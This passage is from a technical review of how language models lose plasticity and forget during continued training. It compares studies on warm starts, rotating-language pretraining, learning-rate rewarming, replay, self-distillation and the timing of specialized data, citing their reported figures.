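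A direct test would start from a checkpoint saved just before learning rate decay and continue pretraining to the same number of tokens both with and without the decay. Researchers would then teach both models the same invented facts at several learning rates and measure what each had learned and forgotten. Yano and colleagues have already trained suitable pairs of models at 1B and 8B parameters, so using them would require only the further training, which takes far less compute than pretraining.

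## Loss of plasticity in networks trained on one task after another

Neural networks that train on a long series of tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, even if the learning rate never decays. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge reported a similar decline in language models with 5 to 314 million weights (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*). The decline also appeared in models trained on one unchanging mixture of text, so neither learning-rate decay nor a change of task is required. However, the reported changes are small, and the explanations they checked did not fit the results.

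### Forgetting old tasks

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 1 and 6 + 1. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. The network learned the new sums easily, but after one round of training on them it could no longer answer the old ones properly. It even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

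*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) contrasts how people and networks forget. In an older experiment, people learned two lists of word pairs, one after the other, and their memory of the first list faded fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar test, and it lost the first list almost completely at a point where people still remembered about half. The network learned both lists when they trained it on them together, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

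Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from forgetting, in which a network learns new material less well than it once did or than a fresh network would. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot earlier material but did not lose plasticity.

### Learning new tasks less well

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an 18-layer image classifier on half of a dataset until it had learned those images, then on the whole dataset. They compared this warm start with training on the whole dataset from random weights. Both networks reached the same accuracy on the training images, but the warm-started one usually did worse on images it had not seen.

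| Dataset and optimizer | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers), Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The first half of the images stayed in the training data, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Learning-rate decay can't either, because Ash and Adams used no learning-rate schedule in any experiment. A few passes through the first half were enough to hurt performance somewhat. Certain combinations of learning rate and batch size removed the difference, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights bore little resemblance to the warm start.

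The warm-start result is only a loose parallel to pretraining, because these classifiers trained on the same images many times, while language models train on most of their text only once.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested much longer sequences. Each task used a pair of categories, such as stop signs and school buses, from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they trained the same network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 new ones before moving on to the next pair. The tasks stay equally hard on average, so falling accuracy means the network is learning less well.

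On early tasks, the network classified up to 88 percent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy at every learning rate tested had dropped to roughly that of a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. A preprint of the study, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a drop from 89 to 77 percent.

In a second experiment, the network learned the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

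### Proposed causes

Dohare and colleagues looked for causes in a sequence of 800 tasks that took less compute to run. Each task scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. They found three changes inside the networks as learning got worse.

Some units became inactive. A unit in these networks outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every image, no gradient passes through the unit and the weights leading into it stop changing. At one learning rate, up to a quarter of the units had become inactive by the end.

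The weights also grew, which can make the curvature of the loss very uneven. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent covers the whole distance to the bottom in the steep direction but only 0.01 percent of it in the flat one. A higher rate would speed up progress in the flat direction but would soon make steps in the steep one unstable.

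Finally, the effective rank of the layers fell. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns of activity in a layer. It is calculated in the same way as the effective number of memory vectors in the work on knowledge entropy, except that each share is the relative strength of one pattern. A low effective rank means that many units duplicate each other, so the network has less variety to build on in the next task.

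Prakash, He and colleagues propose a fourth cause in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They found that before networks fail to learn, directions with useful curvature disappear at the start of each new task, so gradient descent makes little progress. This is almost the opposite of the sharpness that may explain forgetting, where the loss is too steep. A network could have both problems, with a few very steep directions and many flat ones.

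### Resetting and perturbing weights

The simplest remedy is L2 regularization, a penalty for large weights that works much like weight decay. Ash and Adams proposed another, shrink and perturb, which also adds noise:

new weight = λ × old weight + random noise

*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) multiplies each weight by a λ of 0.4, then adds a tenth of a newly drawn starting weight as noise. For example, a weight of 0.50 and a new draw of −0.20 give 0.20 − 0.02, or 0.18. Shrinking all the weights makes the network less confident but mostly preserves which answer it ranks highest, so it keeps much of what it has learned. The noise can make dead units active again.

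Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which replaces only the least useful units:

1. For each unit, keep a running average of its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. From time to time, select the unit with the lowest average in each layer, ignoring any that are still new.
3. Give that unit random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero.

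The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output until it has learned something. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last layer had 512 units, and the procedure replaced about one of them every 200 steps. With this procedure, the network no longer did worse than one retrained from scratch. The procedure also gave the best results on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 1B had a similar aim, but it kept the contents of the little-used memory vectors and only made them more active.

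The success of these remedies does not confirm the explanations behind them. On the scrambled digits, shrink and perturb almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, yet the effective rank was lower than with ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse, although the number of dead units, the size of the weights and the effective rank stayed about the same.

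Adam did particularly badly. About 60 percent of the units died early in training, and the network's ability to learn dropped sharply. This is a concern for language models because most are trained with a version of Adam, although their units rarely shut off as completely as those in this experiment. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that wider networks lose less plasticity, but even networks too large for a single GPU lost some.

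### Eight languages in rotation

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested language models on natural text by training eight GPT-style models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. The models processed 5 billion tokens of each language and then started again with English. Each cycle took 40 billion tokens, and training continued for up to 48 cycles.

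At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese stayed new to the main model. They chose Vietnamese because it belongs to a different language family from the other eight languages, which should limit how much earlier training helps. They measured the validation loss about 100 times during each Vietnamese run and took the area under the curve, which here amounts to the average loss.

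In the larger models, training on the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. The average loss fell by 0.5 percent in the 53M model and by more than 1.5 percent in the 314M model. Eventually the loss began to rise in every model, starting right after the first cycle in the 5M and 12M models and after the seventh in the 83M model.

For a model with an average loss of 3, a 1 percent rise is 0.03, which increases perplexity by about 3 percent. Differences of this size can easily come from other sources. The three smallest models, when trained on a single language before Vietnamese, had an average loss about 2 percent higher after the least helpful language than after English. Testing after Russian every time keeps the effect of the preceding language out of the main comparison.

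### The onset law

To locate the turning point more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also tested the models after Chinese and German, then averaged each result with its neighbors. They took the lowest point of the smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss, counting each 5 billion tokens of one language as a task. They fitted this formula to the eight onsets:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

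P is the number of weights outside the token embeddings, and T is the number of tasks before the onset. The last three columns below are calculated from their data.

| Model | Onset (tasks) | Onset by the formula | Tokens at onset (billions) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 4.5 | 30 | 6,100 |
| 12M | 6 | 9.3 | 30 | 2,500 |
| 27M | 16 | 18.7 | 80 | 2,900 |
| 39M | 18 | 24.8 | 90 | 2,300 |
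| 53M | 54 | 32.0 | 270 | 5,000 |
| 83M | 54 | 46.1 | 270 | 3,200 |
| 106M | 62 | 56.3 | 310 | 2,900 |
| 314M | 118 | 138.4 | 590 | 1,900 |

By this formula, doubling a model's size multiplies the onset by only 1.77, so larger models reach it after fewer tokens per weight. For a model with 1 billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, which puts the onset at 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights, the onset is about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that these estimates are consistent with catastrophic overtraining occurring in OLMo 1B but not in the 7B model.

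The agreement may be a coincidence, because eight uneven points are weak evidence about much larger models. The onset triples between 39M and 53M but does not change between 53M and 83M. The exponent has a standard error of 0.1027, so the data are consistent with an exponent of 1, which would mean the same number of tokens per weight at every size. Even if a power law is correct, the 95 percent range for the fitted line is about 0.8 to 4.2 trillion tokens at 1 billion weights, and about 2.4 to 34 trillion at 7 billion.

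The form of the law is uncertain too. The researchers fitted three other formulas, which give very different onsets for a 1B model:

| Formula | Onset at 1B (tasks) | Tokens (trillions) | Error on left-out models (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant increase for each doubling of size | 127 | 0.6 | 24.6 |
| Power law | 360 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| Straight line | 372 | 1.9 | 31.1 |
| Exponential | 4,009 | 20 | 588.9 |

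The last column gives the typical error when each formula predicts one model's onset from the other seven. The power law has the lowest error, but a straight line fits all eight points almost as well.

The onset is the point where the loss of plasticity starts to outweigh the help from other languages, so plasticity may begin to fall earlier. Larger models gained more from the other languages, so their later onset may partly reflect better transfer instead of slower loss of plasticity. In OLMo 1B, by contrast, the decline was in scores after instruction tuning, and the learning rate had been falling throughout.

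### Constant learning rate and unchanging data

Ordinary pretraining mixes its sources rather than switching from one language to the next. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also trained the 5M, 12M and 27M models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and tested how well they learned Vietnamese after every 5 billion tokens. All three eventually became worse at learning it, the 5M model before the 27M model.

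When trained on mixed text, the 27M model was learning Vietnamese less well after 475 billion tokens than at its first test. With rotating languages, this happened after 320 billion tokens. The difference does not necessarily mean that mixed data slowed the decline, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens in the mixed-text run and after 40 billion in the rotating-language run.

In both experiments, the learning rate rose during warmup and then stayed constant, so decay can't have caused the decline. Unlike the last OLMo 1B checkpoint in Kim and colleagues' main experiment, the models also didn't jump from a very low learning rate to a high one when the Vietnamese test began. In the rotating runs, the researchers reset the optimizer at every change of language, which rules out outdated running averages as the cause. These results are good evidence that more training alone can make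 a small language model worse at learning.

Whether this matters for models of ordinary size is less clear. At 475 billion tokens, the 27M model had seen about 17,000 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo 1B at the end of pretraining. At the same ratio, a 1B model would need 17 trillion tokens before it learned Vietnamese less well than it had near the start. The test also used 5 billion tokens of a new language, and a small change in average loss over such a long run is weak evidence of how well a model would learn a few new facts.

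A model could become slower to learn without becoming more fragile, so the results are consistent with those from SmolLM3, where the damage from rounding stayed nearly level while the learning rate was constant.

### Internal measures that did not track the decline

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked whether inactive units, growing weights or changes in attention could explain the loss of plasticity they saw. They counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1 percent of the average for its layer. Each measure changed during training, but none matched the decline in all three models they studied most closely.

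| Measure | Results that don't fit |
|---|---|
| Average size of the weights | grew in the 53M model while learning improved; shrank in the 106M model while learning got worse |
| Dormant units | became more common in the 53M and 106M models, but not in the 12M model after cycle 5, although it lost the most plasticity |
| Attention heads focused on very few tokens | became more common in the 53M model and less common in the 106M model |
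| Attention heads spread almost evenly over the text | became more common before the onset in the 106M model but after it in the 12M model |

In the 53M model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer became dormant. Such damage may contribute to the decline in some models, but it can't be the general cause if the 12M model declined further without it.

All the models used the standard weight decay of 0.1, so weight decay of that strength does not prevent the loss of plasticity. Han and colleagues' results suggest that stronger weight decay might help, but they didn't test long sequences of tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not report effective rank or curvature, so those two explanations remain untested in their models.

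### Other tests that include language models

Sudden changes may still make the problem worse. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) compared sudden and gradual switches between tasks on two kinds of image task and two kinds of synthetic text task. One text task was to memorize random pairs of strings, and the other to learn a cipher in which each output letter depends on two input letters. They made the switches gradual by blending the old and new images or labels, or by slowly raising the share of examples from the new task.

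Networks kept their plasticity for longer when the tasks changed gradually. Liu and Mou argue that a small change in the task moves the minimum of the loss only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. After a sudden change, the weights may end up near a much worse minimum. Their proof assumes plain gradient descent with small steps, and their text model had only one layer. Still, Patil and colleagues used a similar remedy in a much larger model, OLMo 1B, where switching gradually from pretraining text to instructions removed the decline.

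Replay can itself reduce plasticity. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on 100 categories in ten stages, mixing in varying numbers of stored examples from earlier stages. With more stored examples, the classifiers forgot less but were also less accurate on new categories. Dilution probably explains part of this drop in accuracy, since new examples make up a smaller share of the training data. But the training loss fell further when the researchers reset the weights before each stage, which suggests that the old weights were also a poor starting point.

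Their remedy combines replay with resetting the least active weights to their pretrained values and keeping a running average of all the weights. It improved accuracy in the image classifiers and in language models fine-tuned on a series of instruction datasets. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues object that the language experiments covered only eight tasks, which may be too few to show a loss of plasticity.

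Returning weights to their pretrained values is safer for a language model than randomizing them, because most of its abilities come from pretraining. *FIRE* reports that resetting every weight worked poorly in continued pretraining, unlike in its image experiments. The reset model did not outperform the original, even though the original had lost plasticity.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, instead trace part of the loss of plasticity to the output layer. They trained language models on about 100 million tokens of PubMed text at a constant learning rate, then fine-tuned checkpoints saved during this training on school mathematics, Python code and general questions. Later checkpoints learned these three tasks more slowly than earlier ones did, but learned further PubMed text about as well.

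The output layer has one vector for each token, and the model uses these vectors to score the candidates for the next token. During training, the error signal passes back through the same vectors to reach the other layers. For a single prediction, the signal that arrives is

vector of the correct token − average of all token vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities

If the model is undecided between two tokens with similar vectors, the two terms nearly cancel and the other layers receive only a weak training signal. Ren and colleagues divide the squared size of this signal by the squared size of the error before it passes through the output layer. If the two tokens are equally likely, halving the distance between their vectors cuts this ratio to a quarter.

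The ratio fell during PubMed training for the three unrelated tasks but not for PubMed itself. It fell almost identically with weight decays of 0 and 0.1. Restoring the original output layer before fine-tuning recovered part of the models' learning speed. The gain tended to be larger where the ratio had fallen further, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Restoring the output layer is a direct intervention, so it is better evidence than the correlations within a run. But it may also undo ordinary forgetting. If PubMed training damaged a model's skill in mathematics or code, the model would start fine-tuning with a higher loss and appear to learn more slowly. Restoring the original output layer could then recover some of that skill before any new learning. Changes to the output layer also can't explain the ImageNet results, because Dohare and colleagues reset that layer before every task and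 the networks still lost plasticity.

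## Updating finished models with new knowledge

Someone updating a finished model usually can't go back to an earlier checkpoint but can choose how to train the model further. Low learning rates, replay of older text and penalties for changing the model's existing predictions all reduce forgetting, often with little loss in new learning. These choices can offset much of the disadvantage of starting from a late checkpoint. In Kim and colleagues' sweep, the last OLMo 1B checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest one at a low learning rate, and Patil and colleagues removed the decline in instruction tuning by switching data gradually. But most newer experiments used only finished models, so they don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have done better.

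### Raising the learning rate again

If a finished model's learning rate ended at zero, as in OLMo 2, any further training has to raise it again, which researchers call rewarming. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Thérien and colleagues, 2023) and *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) found that higher rates cause more forgetting. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same in fine-tuning between runs with equal loss on the new data, the comparison Rofin and colleagues also used.

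Öncel and colleagues ran the most detailed recent sweep of learning rates, using Gemma 3 1B. The learning rate rose from zero to its peak over 500 steps and then fell to a tenth of the peak. They tested the model on questions about the news and on 13 general benchmarks. Their paper mentions nine peak rates in the text but lists 11 in the tables, and five of those appear here. The news scores run from 0 to 1 and weight each possible answer equally, so a model can't do well by always giving the most common one.

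| Peak learning rate | News after the cutoff | News before the cutoff | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | 0.465 | 0.455 | 0.47 |
| 0.00001 | 0.485 | 0.475 | 0.46 |
| 0.00003 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.525 | 0.465 | 0.49 |
| 0.0003 | 0.460 | 0.430 | 0.52 |

Up to 0.00003, a higher learning rate improves answers about both recent and older events. At 0.0001, the model does about as well on recent events but loses most of its gain on older ones, and at 0.0003 both gains are gone. Scores on the general benchmarks keep improving, but nearly all of that improvement comes from three tests on which this model started far below the other five models in the study, so it may mostly have learned to handle their question formats.

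The best learning rate varies widely between models. OLMo 2 1B improved from 0.45 to 0.50 on the news questions at a rate of 0.000001, but dropped to 0.44 at 0.000026, which is close to the best rate for Gemma. Both rates are far below the 0.0004 used in the main experiment on invented facts, where late checkpoints did worst. OLMo 2 7B was trained at only one rate, so the ranking of the six models by how much they learned partly reflects how thoroughly the researchers searched for a good rate.

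### Learning from news after the cutoff date

Öncel and colleagues took their training text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using only web snapshots from after each model's cutoff. The snapshots ran from March 2024 to June 2025 for five of the models and from mid-August 2024 onwards for Gemma. The main set had 6 billion tokens. A larger set of 40 billion tokens, with a looser quality filter, gave the same news scores for Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B and only slightly better ones for OLMo 2 1B. Training Gemma on the smaller set seven times did not help either. In the two models the researchers followed through training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run.

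The questions come from Daily Oracle, a benchmark of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. Most of the models have a December 2023 cutoff. About 25,000 questions concern events before that cutoff, and 9,700 concern later events.

An average score can stay level while a model learns some answers and loses others, so the researchers counted both kinds of change. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions the model answered wrongly before the update and correctly afterward. The second is the percentage that changed from right to wrong.

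| Model | Older events, true or false | Newer events, true or false | Older events, multiple choice | Newer events, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 / 9.3 | 25.3 / 13.1 | 7.8 / 5.7 | 11.8 / 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 / 13.1 | 20.6 / 15.6 | 2.9 / 4.0 | 6.2 / 1.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 / 12.3 | 21.5 / 16.7 | 15.1 / 11.7 | 11.3 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 / 10.4 | 18.1 / 13.2 | 8.2 / 10.8 | 8.8 / 2.4 |
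| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 / 8.5 | 16.0 / 14.2 | 4.8 / 3.7 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 / 10.2 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 1.1 |

Models that gained many correct answers also lost many. Across 191 pairs of gains and losses from different models, learning rates and training methods, the share of answers lost was about 0.6 times the share gained, plus 2.5 percentage points. A run that corrects 20 percent of the answers should therefore lose about 14.5 percent. Both shares rose with the learning rate, and gains exceeded losses by the most at intermediate rates. At the highest rates, Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B lost more answers than they gained.

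Answers can change because a model is guessing, not because it has learned or forgotten a fact. A model that guessed at random on every true-or-false question, both before and after the update, would appear to learn 25 percent of the answers and forget another 25 percent. Before the update, most of these models answered 54 to 58 percent of the true-or-false questions about recent events correctly, which is close to chance. The multiple-choice results are more convincing because guessing succeeds less often. On recent events, every model gained more correct multiple-choice answers than it lost.

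The counts also don't match the accuracy tables in the same paper. For OLMo 2 7B on older true-or-false questions, the counts imply a gain of 16.7 points, but the tables show a gain of 7, from 62 to 69 percent. The two gains should be identical, so the exact counts for that model are unreliable.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from new facts. Öncel and colleagues wrote another set of questions from pages published after their last training snapshot, so the models could not have read the answers. Five of the six models still improved, and the average gain across all six was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the main set of recent questions. They take this as evidence that the models did not simply memorize pages. But it also suggests that more than half of the measured gain could come from something other than particular facts, such as familiarity with recent circumstances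 or more sensible answers to this kind of question.

The updates did little damage elsewhere. Each model's average over the 13 general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of its starting value, and the largest loss on a single test was about 0.06, for the two OLMo models on common-sense questions. The training data help explain this. About 60 to 70 percent of the web addresses in each snapshot had appeared in earlier ones, so some of the text was probably in the original training data, or close to it, and protected old knowledge even though no one had added it for that purpose.

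Repeated updates worked about as well as a single large one. The researchers split the new text into three six-month periods and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them in order. Its score on events from the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.589, compared with 0.591 after a single pass through all the text. Its score on events from before 2024 ended almost unchanged, at 0.535. Three updates are too few to show the slow loss of plasticity seen in other networks over dozens or hundreds of tasks.

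### Replay

Developers usually mix older text into the new data to prevent forgetting, but this replay can also help the model learn the new data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were specialized. They measured how much more specialized data a model without replay would have needed to reach the same loss on that data.

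| Specialized data | Separate fine-tuning stage | One continuous schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 times | 2.06 times |
| Mathematics | 1.49 times | 1.85 times |
| Code | 1.09 times | 1.53 times |

For instructions, replay therefore helped almost as much as doubling the specialized data. The benefit shrank when some of that data was moved into pretraining, and replay no longer helped once three quarters of it was there. Replay also requires more computation for the same number of passes through the new data. If half of all training steps use old text, the run takes twice as long, and if 80 percent do, five times as long.

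Kotha and Liang also tested finished Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. Meta has not released the original training data, so they replayed similar public text instead. Replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percent on a web navigation test, and by 2 percent on questions in Basque after training on 200 million tokens of Basque. Neither test measured recall of new facts.

**Why replay and penalties may differ**

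*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of how replay affects a model's knowledge of facts. The theory covers a single-layer transformer in which every token in a sentence adds to the score of each possible answer. Training moves these scores towards values that reflect how often each token occurs with each answer. If training continues on new text alone, the scores eventually depend only on the frequencies in that text.

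With replay, the model converges to a mixture of the old and new associations. Suppose the token "John" always goes with "mathematics" in the old text and always with "physics" in the new. If 90 percent of the training data is new, the target for this token is 90 percent physics and 10 percent mathematics. The old association weakens but doesn't disappear, and other tokens, such as a surname, can help the model choose the right answer.

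The main alternative is a penalty for moving weights away from their old values. Elastic weight consolidation is a common version, which gives a larger penalty to weights that seem important for earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that such penalties slow forgetting without changing where training ends up. This can't be true of every penalty. Take a single weight whose old value is 0 and whose best value for the new data is 1. If the new loss has a curvature of 1, a penalty of strength k on a weight of importance w moves the endpoint to

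1 / (1 + kw)

With k at 1, a weight of full importance stops at 0.5, halfway between its old and new values. A weight with an importance of 0.01 stops at 0.99, almost where it would stop with no penalty. The argument therefore requires each old fact to depend on some weights that have very little importance. The researchers consider this unavoidable in a model that stores many facts, because a fact survives only if all the weights it depends on are protected.

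They tested the theory on a larger network with 160 million weights, trained first on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on biographies of 20,000 others. Elastic weight consolidation slowed the early forgetting, but the model eventually forgot as many of the old facts as it did without it. They also tried replaying text the model had generated itself, which is useful when the original data are unavailable. The table gives the percentage of old facts for which the model still produced the correct first token.

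| How the model generates old text | 50% replay | 20% replay | 10% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a special token | 21.0 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| From random pieces of the new text | 19.0 | 16.6 | 11.0 |
| From the pieces that receive most attention | 55.9 | 49.8 | 22.0 |
| The same, with the first six layers frozen | 59.1 | 55.7 | 44.8 |

In every case the model learned about 94 percent of the new facts by the same measure. With generated text, only the version with frozen layers supports Wang and colleagues' claim that even 10 percent replay preserves a substantial amount of old knowledge. The first two methods may have preserved little, since models that had failed to learn such facts in a usable form scored about 15 percent in another of the team's tests. The content of the replayed text matters more here than its share. Replaying one real old biography for every person also preserved more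 than replaying two for half of them.

**Protecting predictions instead of weights**

Another method penalizes changes in the model's predictions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model serves as a reference:

1. Train the model for one pass on questions it can already answer, so that it learns the format.
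2. Save a frozen copy.
3. Continue training on a mixture of 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones.
4. At each step, add a penalty for differences between the next-token probabilities of the two models.

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Self-distillation lowered it by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts, within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. Several methods that restrict the weights, including elastic weight consolidation and stronger weight decay, left accuracy on the old facts at 78 to 84 percent, compared with 78 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 91 percent for self-distillation. These results agree with the theory that protecting individual weights is not enough, although they come from a different kind of fine-tuning.

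In *InstructReplay* (2026), Shi, Kou and Zhou combine this idea with replay. They had three instruction-tuned models answer 9,600 general instructions and saved the answers. During training on new facts, these answers made up half of the sequences in each batch, and the model was trained to match its original predictions on them. The average drop in score on five general benchmarks shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

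Most of the damage they prevented was a change in how the models answered. After ordinary fine-tuning on short factual answers, the typical response to one set of instructions shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores collapsed on tests that require a written answer but barely changed on MMLU, where the researchers only compared the probabilities of the options. A shift towards short answers can therefore look like a serious loss of ability. Such a shift is less likely to explain the forgetting in Kim and colleagues' sweep, because they used multiple-choice tests and trained on medical abstracts.

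### Forgetting that partly reverses

Even a real drop in factual recall may not be permanent. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, without replay, and tracked 422 facts it could already recall. The new facts in one run were about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, nationalities and languages, and those in another were about real products whose manufacturers the model could not name. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

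| | Before | Step 80 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old facts recalled, training on invented people | 87% | 28% | 38% |
| New facts recalled, invented people | | 3% | 90% |
| Old facts recalled, training on real products | 87% | 73% | 55% |
| New facts recalled, real products | | 46% | 100% |

With invented people, the model lost most of the old facts before it had learned almost any new ones. Its recall of the old facts then partly recovered, even though they never appeared in the training data, but later began to decline slowly. With real products, recall fell more gradually but never recovered.

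Palit and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of memory. Early in fine-tuning, the network learns that the new facts' answers all belong to a particular group. This pushes its internal representations of all facts, old and new, in the same direction, so that answers from that group score highest for every fact. Because the network also rescales each representation to a fixed length (normalization), the part that identifies each individual fact shrinks as the shared part grows.

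At first the shared part helps with the new facts, because the individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the individual answers, the shared part interferes, so training reduces it again and the old facts become accessible. For real products, the shared part remains useful because the kind of product is a clue to its manufacturer, so there is no need for training to reduce it.

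Two further results support this account. In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, the network recalled only 12 percent of the old facts at the lowest point, but for 86 percent of those facts it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in the old group. The researchers also removed the direction of strongest change from the change in each of OLMo's weight matrices. In the run with invented people, this raised recall of the old facts at step 80 from 28 to 77 percent, whereas removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit is a poor remedy, because at step 400 it also cut recall of the new facts from 90 to 40 percent.

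Replay protects against the temporary collapse more than against the slow decline. In the simplest version of the model, the researchers replayed 16 of 128 old facts and measured recall of the other 112. At its lowest point, recall was 50 percent with replay and 17 percent without it. By the end, it was 62 percent with replay and 54 percent without it.

**What a single measurement can miss**

At step 80, the invented people had caused OLMo to forget about four times as much as the real products had, with losses of 59 and 14 points. At step 400 the losses were 49 and 32 points, a ratio of about 1.5. Both measurements are correct, but a study that tested OLMo at only one of these steps would miss how much the gap narrowed.

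The same error can affect comparisons between pretraining checkpoints. If one checkpoint learns faster than another, the two may be in different phases after the same number of steps. In the small transformer, changing only the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, although the network had learned a similar share of the new facts each time. A better method would be to test old and new facts repeatedly and compare checkpoints that have learned the same amount. It could also check whether the model still ranks the old answers above similar ones.

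It is unclear how much of the extra forgetting in late checkpoints is temporary. Palit and colleagues used one finished language model and chose new answers from a separate group. Medical abstracts and instructions are more varied, so a shared shift may be weaker there.

Kaplan and colleagues found that forgetting also depends on the kind of new fact. When they taught a model facts about invented places with realistic names, it began to make mistakes about real cities, and more new facts caused more mistakes. When the places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. A lack of storage space can't easily explain this difference. They attribute the forgetting to overlap between the representations of old and new names, which would affect an early checkpoint too.

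### When specialized data should enter

Developers who control pretraining can add specialized text before the model is finished. For *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens and varied when they added the specialized text. They then fine-tuned the models and measured the loss on the new task and on general web text.

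Including code in the training mixture helped with later fine-tuning on code, and including mathematics helped with mathematics, but general instructions and better web pages made almost no difference. In the 1B model, a mixture with 20 percent code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.17 to 1.89. Mixing in code also worked better than switching to it completely. A 160M model that trained on 20 percent code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards ended with a Python loss of 2.13, against 2.22 for one that switched to pure code at 83 billion. The first model also had a lower loss on web text, and it processed only about half as much code. But it started training on code much earlier, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from mixing and how much from timing.

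Liu and colleagues tested timing more directly with the 70M and 160M models. They introduced code at several points between 12 and 105 billion tokens, as 10 to 80 percent of the mixture. Starting early with 80 percent code worked best, but when code was introduced at 105 billion tokens, 80 percent did substantially worse than 10 percent. They suggest that the model has a "plasticity window", after which a larger share of new data can't make up for a late start.

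In this experiment, too, the learning rate varied with the starting point. Pretraining followed a cosine schedule, so the rate was about 98 percent of its peak at the earliest starting point but only 8 to 17 percent at the latest, depending on the schedule's floor. A late start also left less time to train on code. Neither difference explains why, at the same late starting point, a mix with 80 percent code gave worse results than one with 10 percent, since the learning rate was the same and the model saw more code. If the model had only become slower to learn, the extra code should have helped little, but it should not have made the results worse. The sudden change in the data is a more likely cause, which would fit Patil and colleagues' success with a gradual switch.

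Kotha and Liang also found that moving some of the specialized data into the first stage, in addition to replay, raised the gain in data efficiency from 1.85 to 2.49 times for mathematics and from 2.06 to 4.80 times for instructions. It made no difference for code.

### Starting before the learning rate decays

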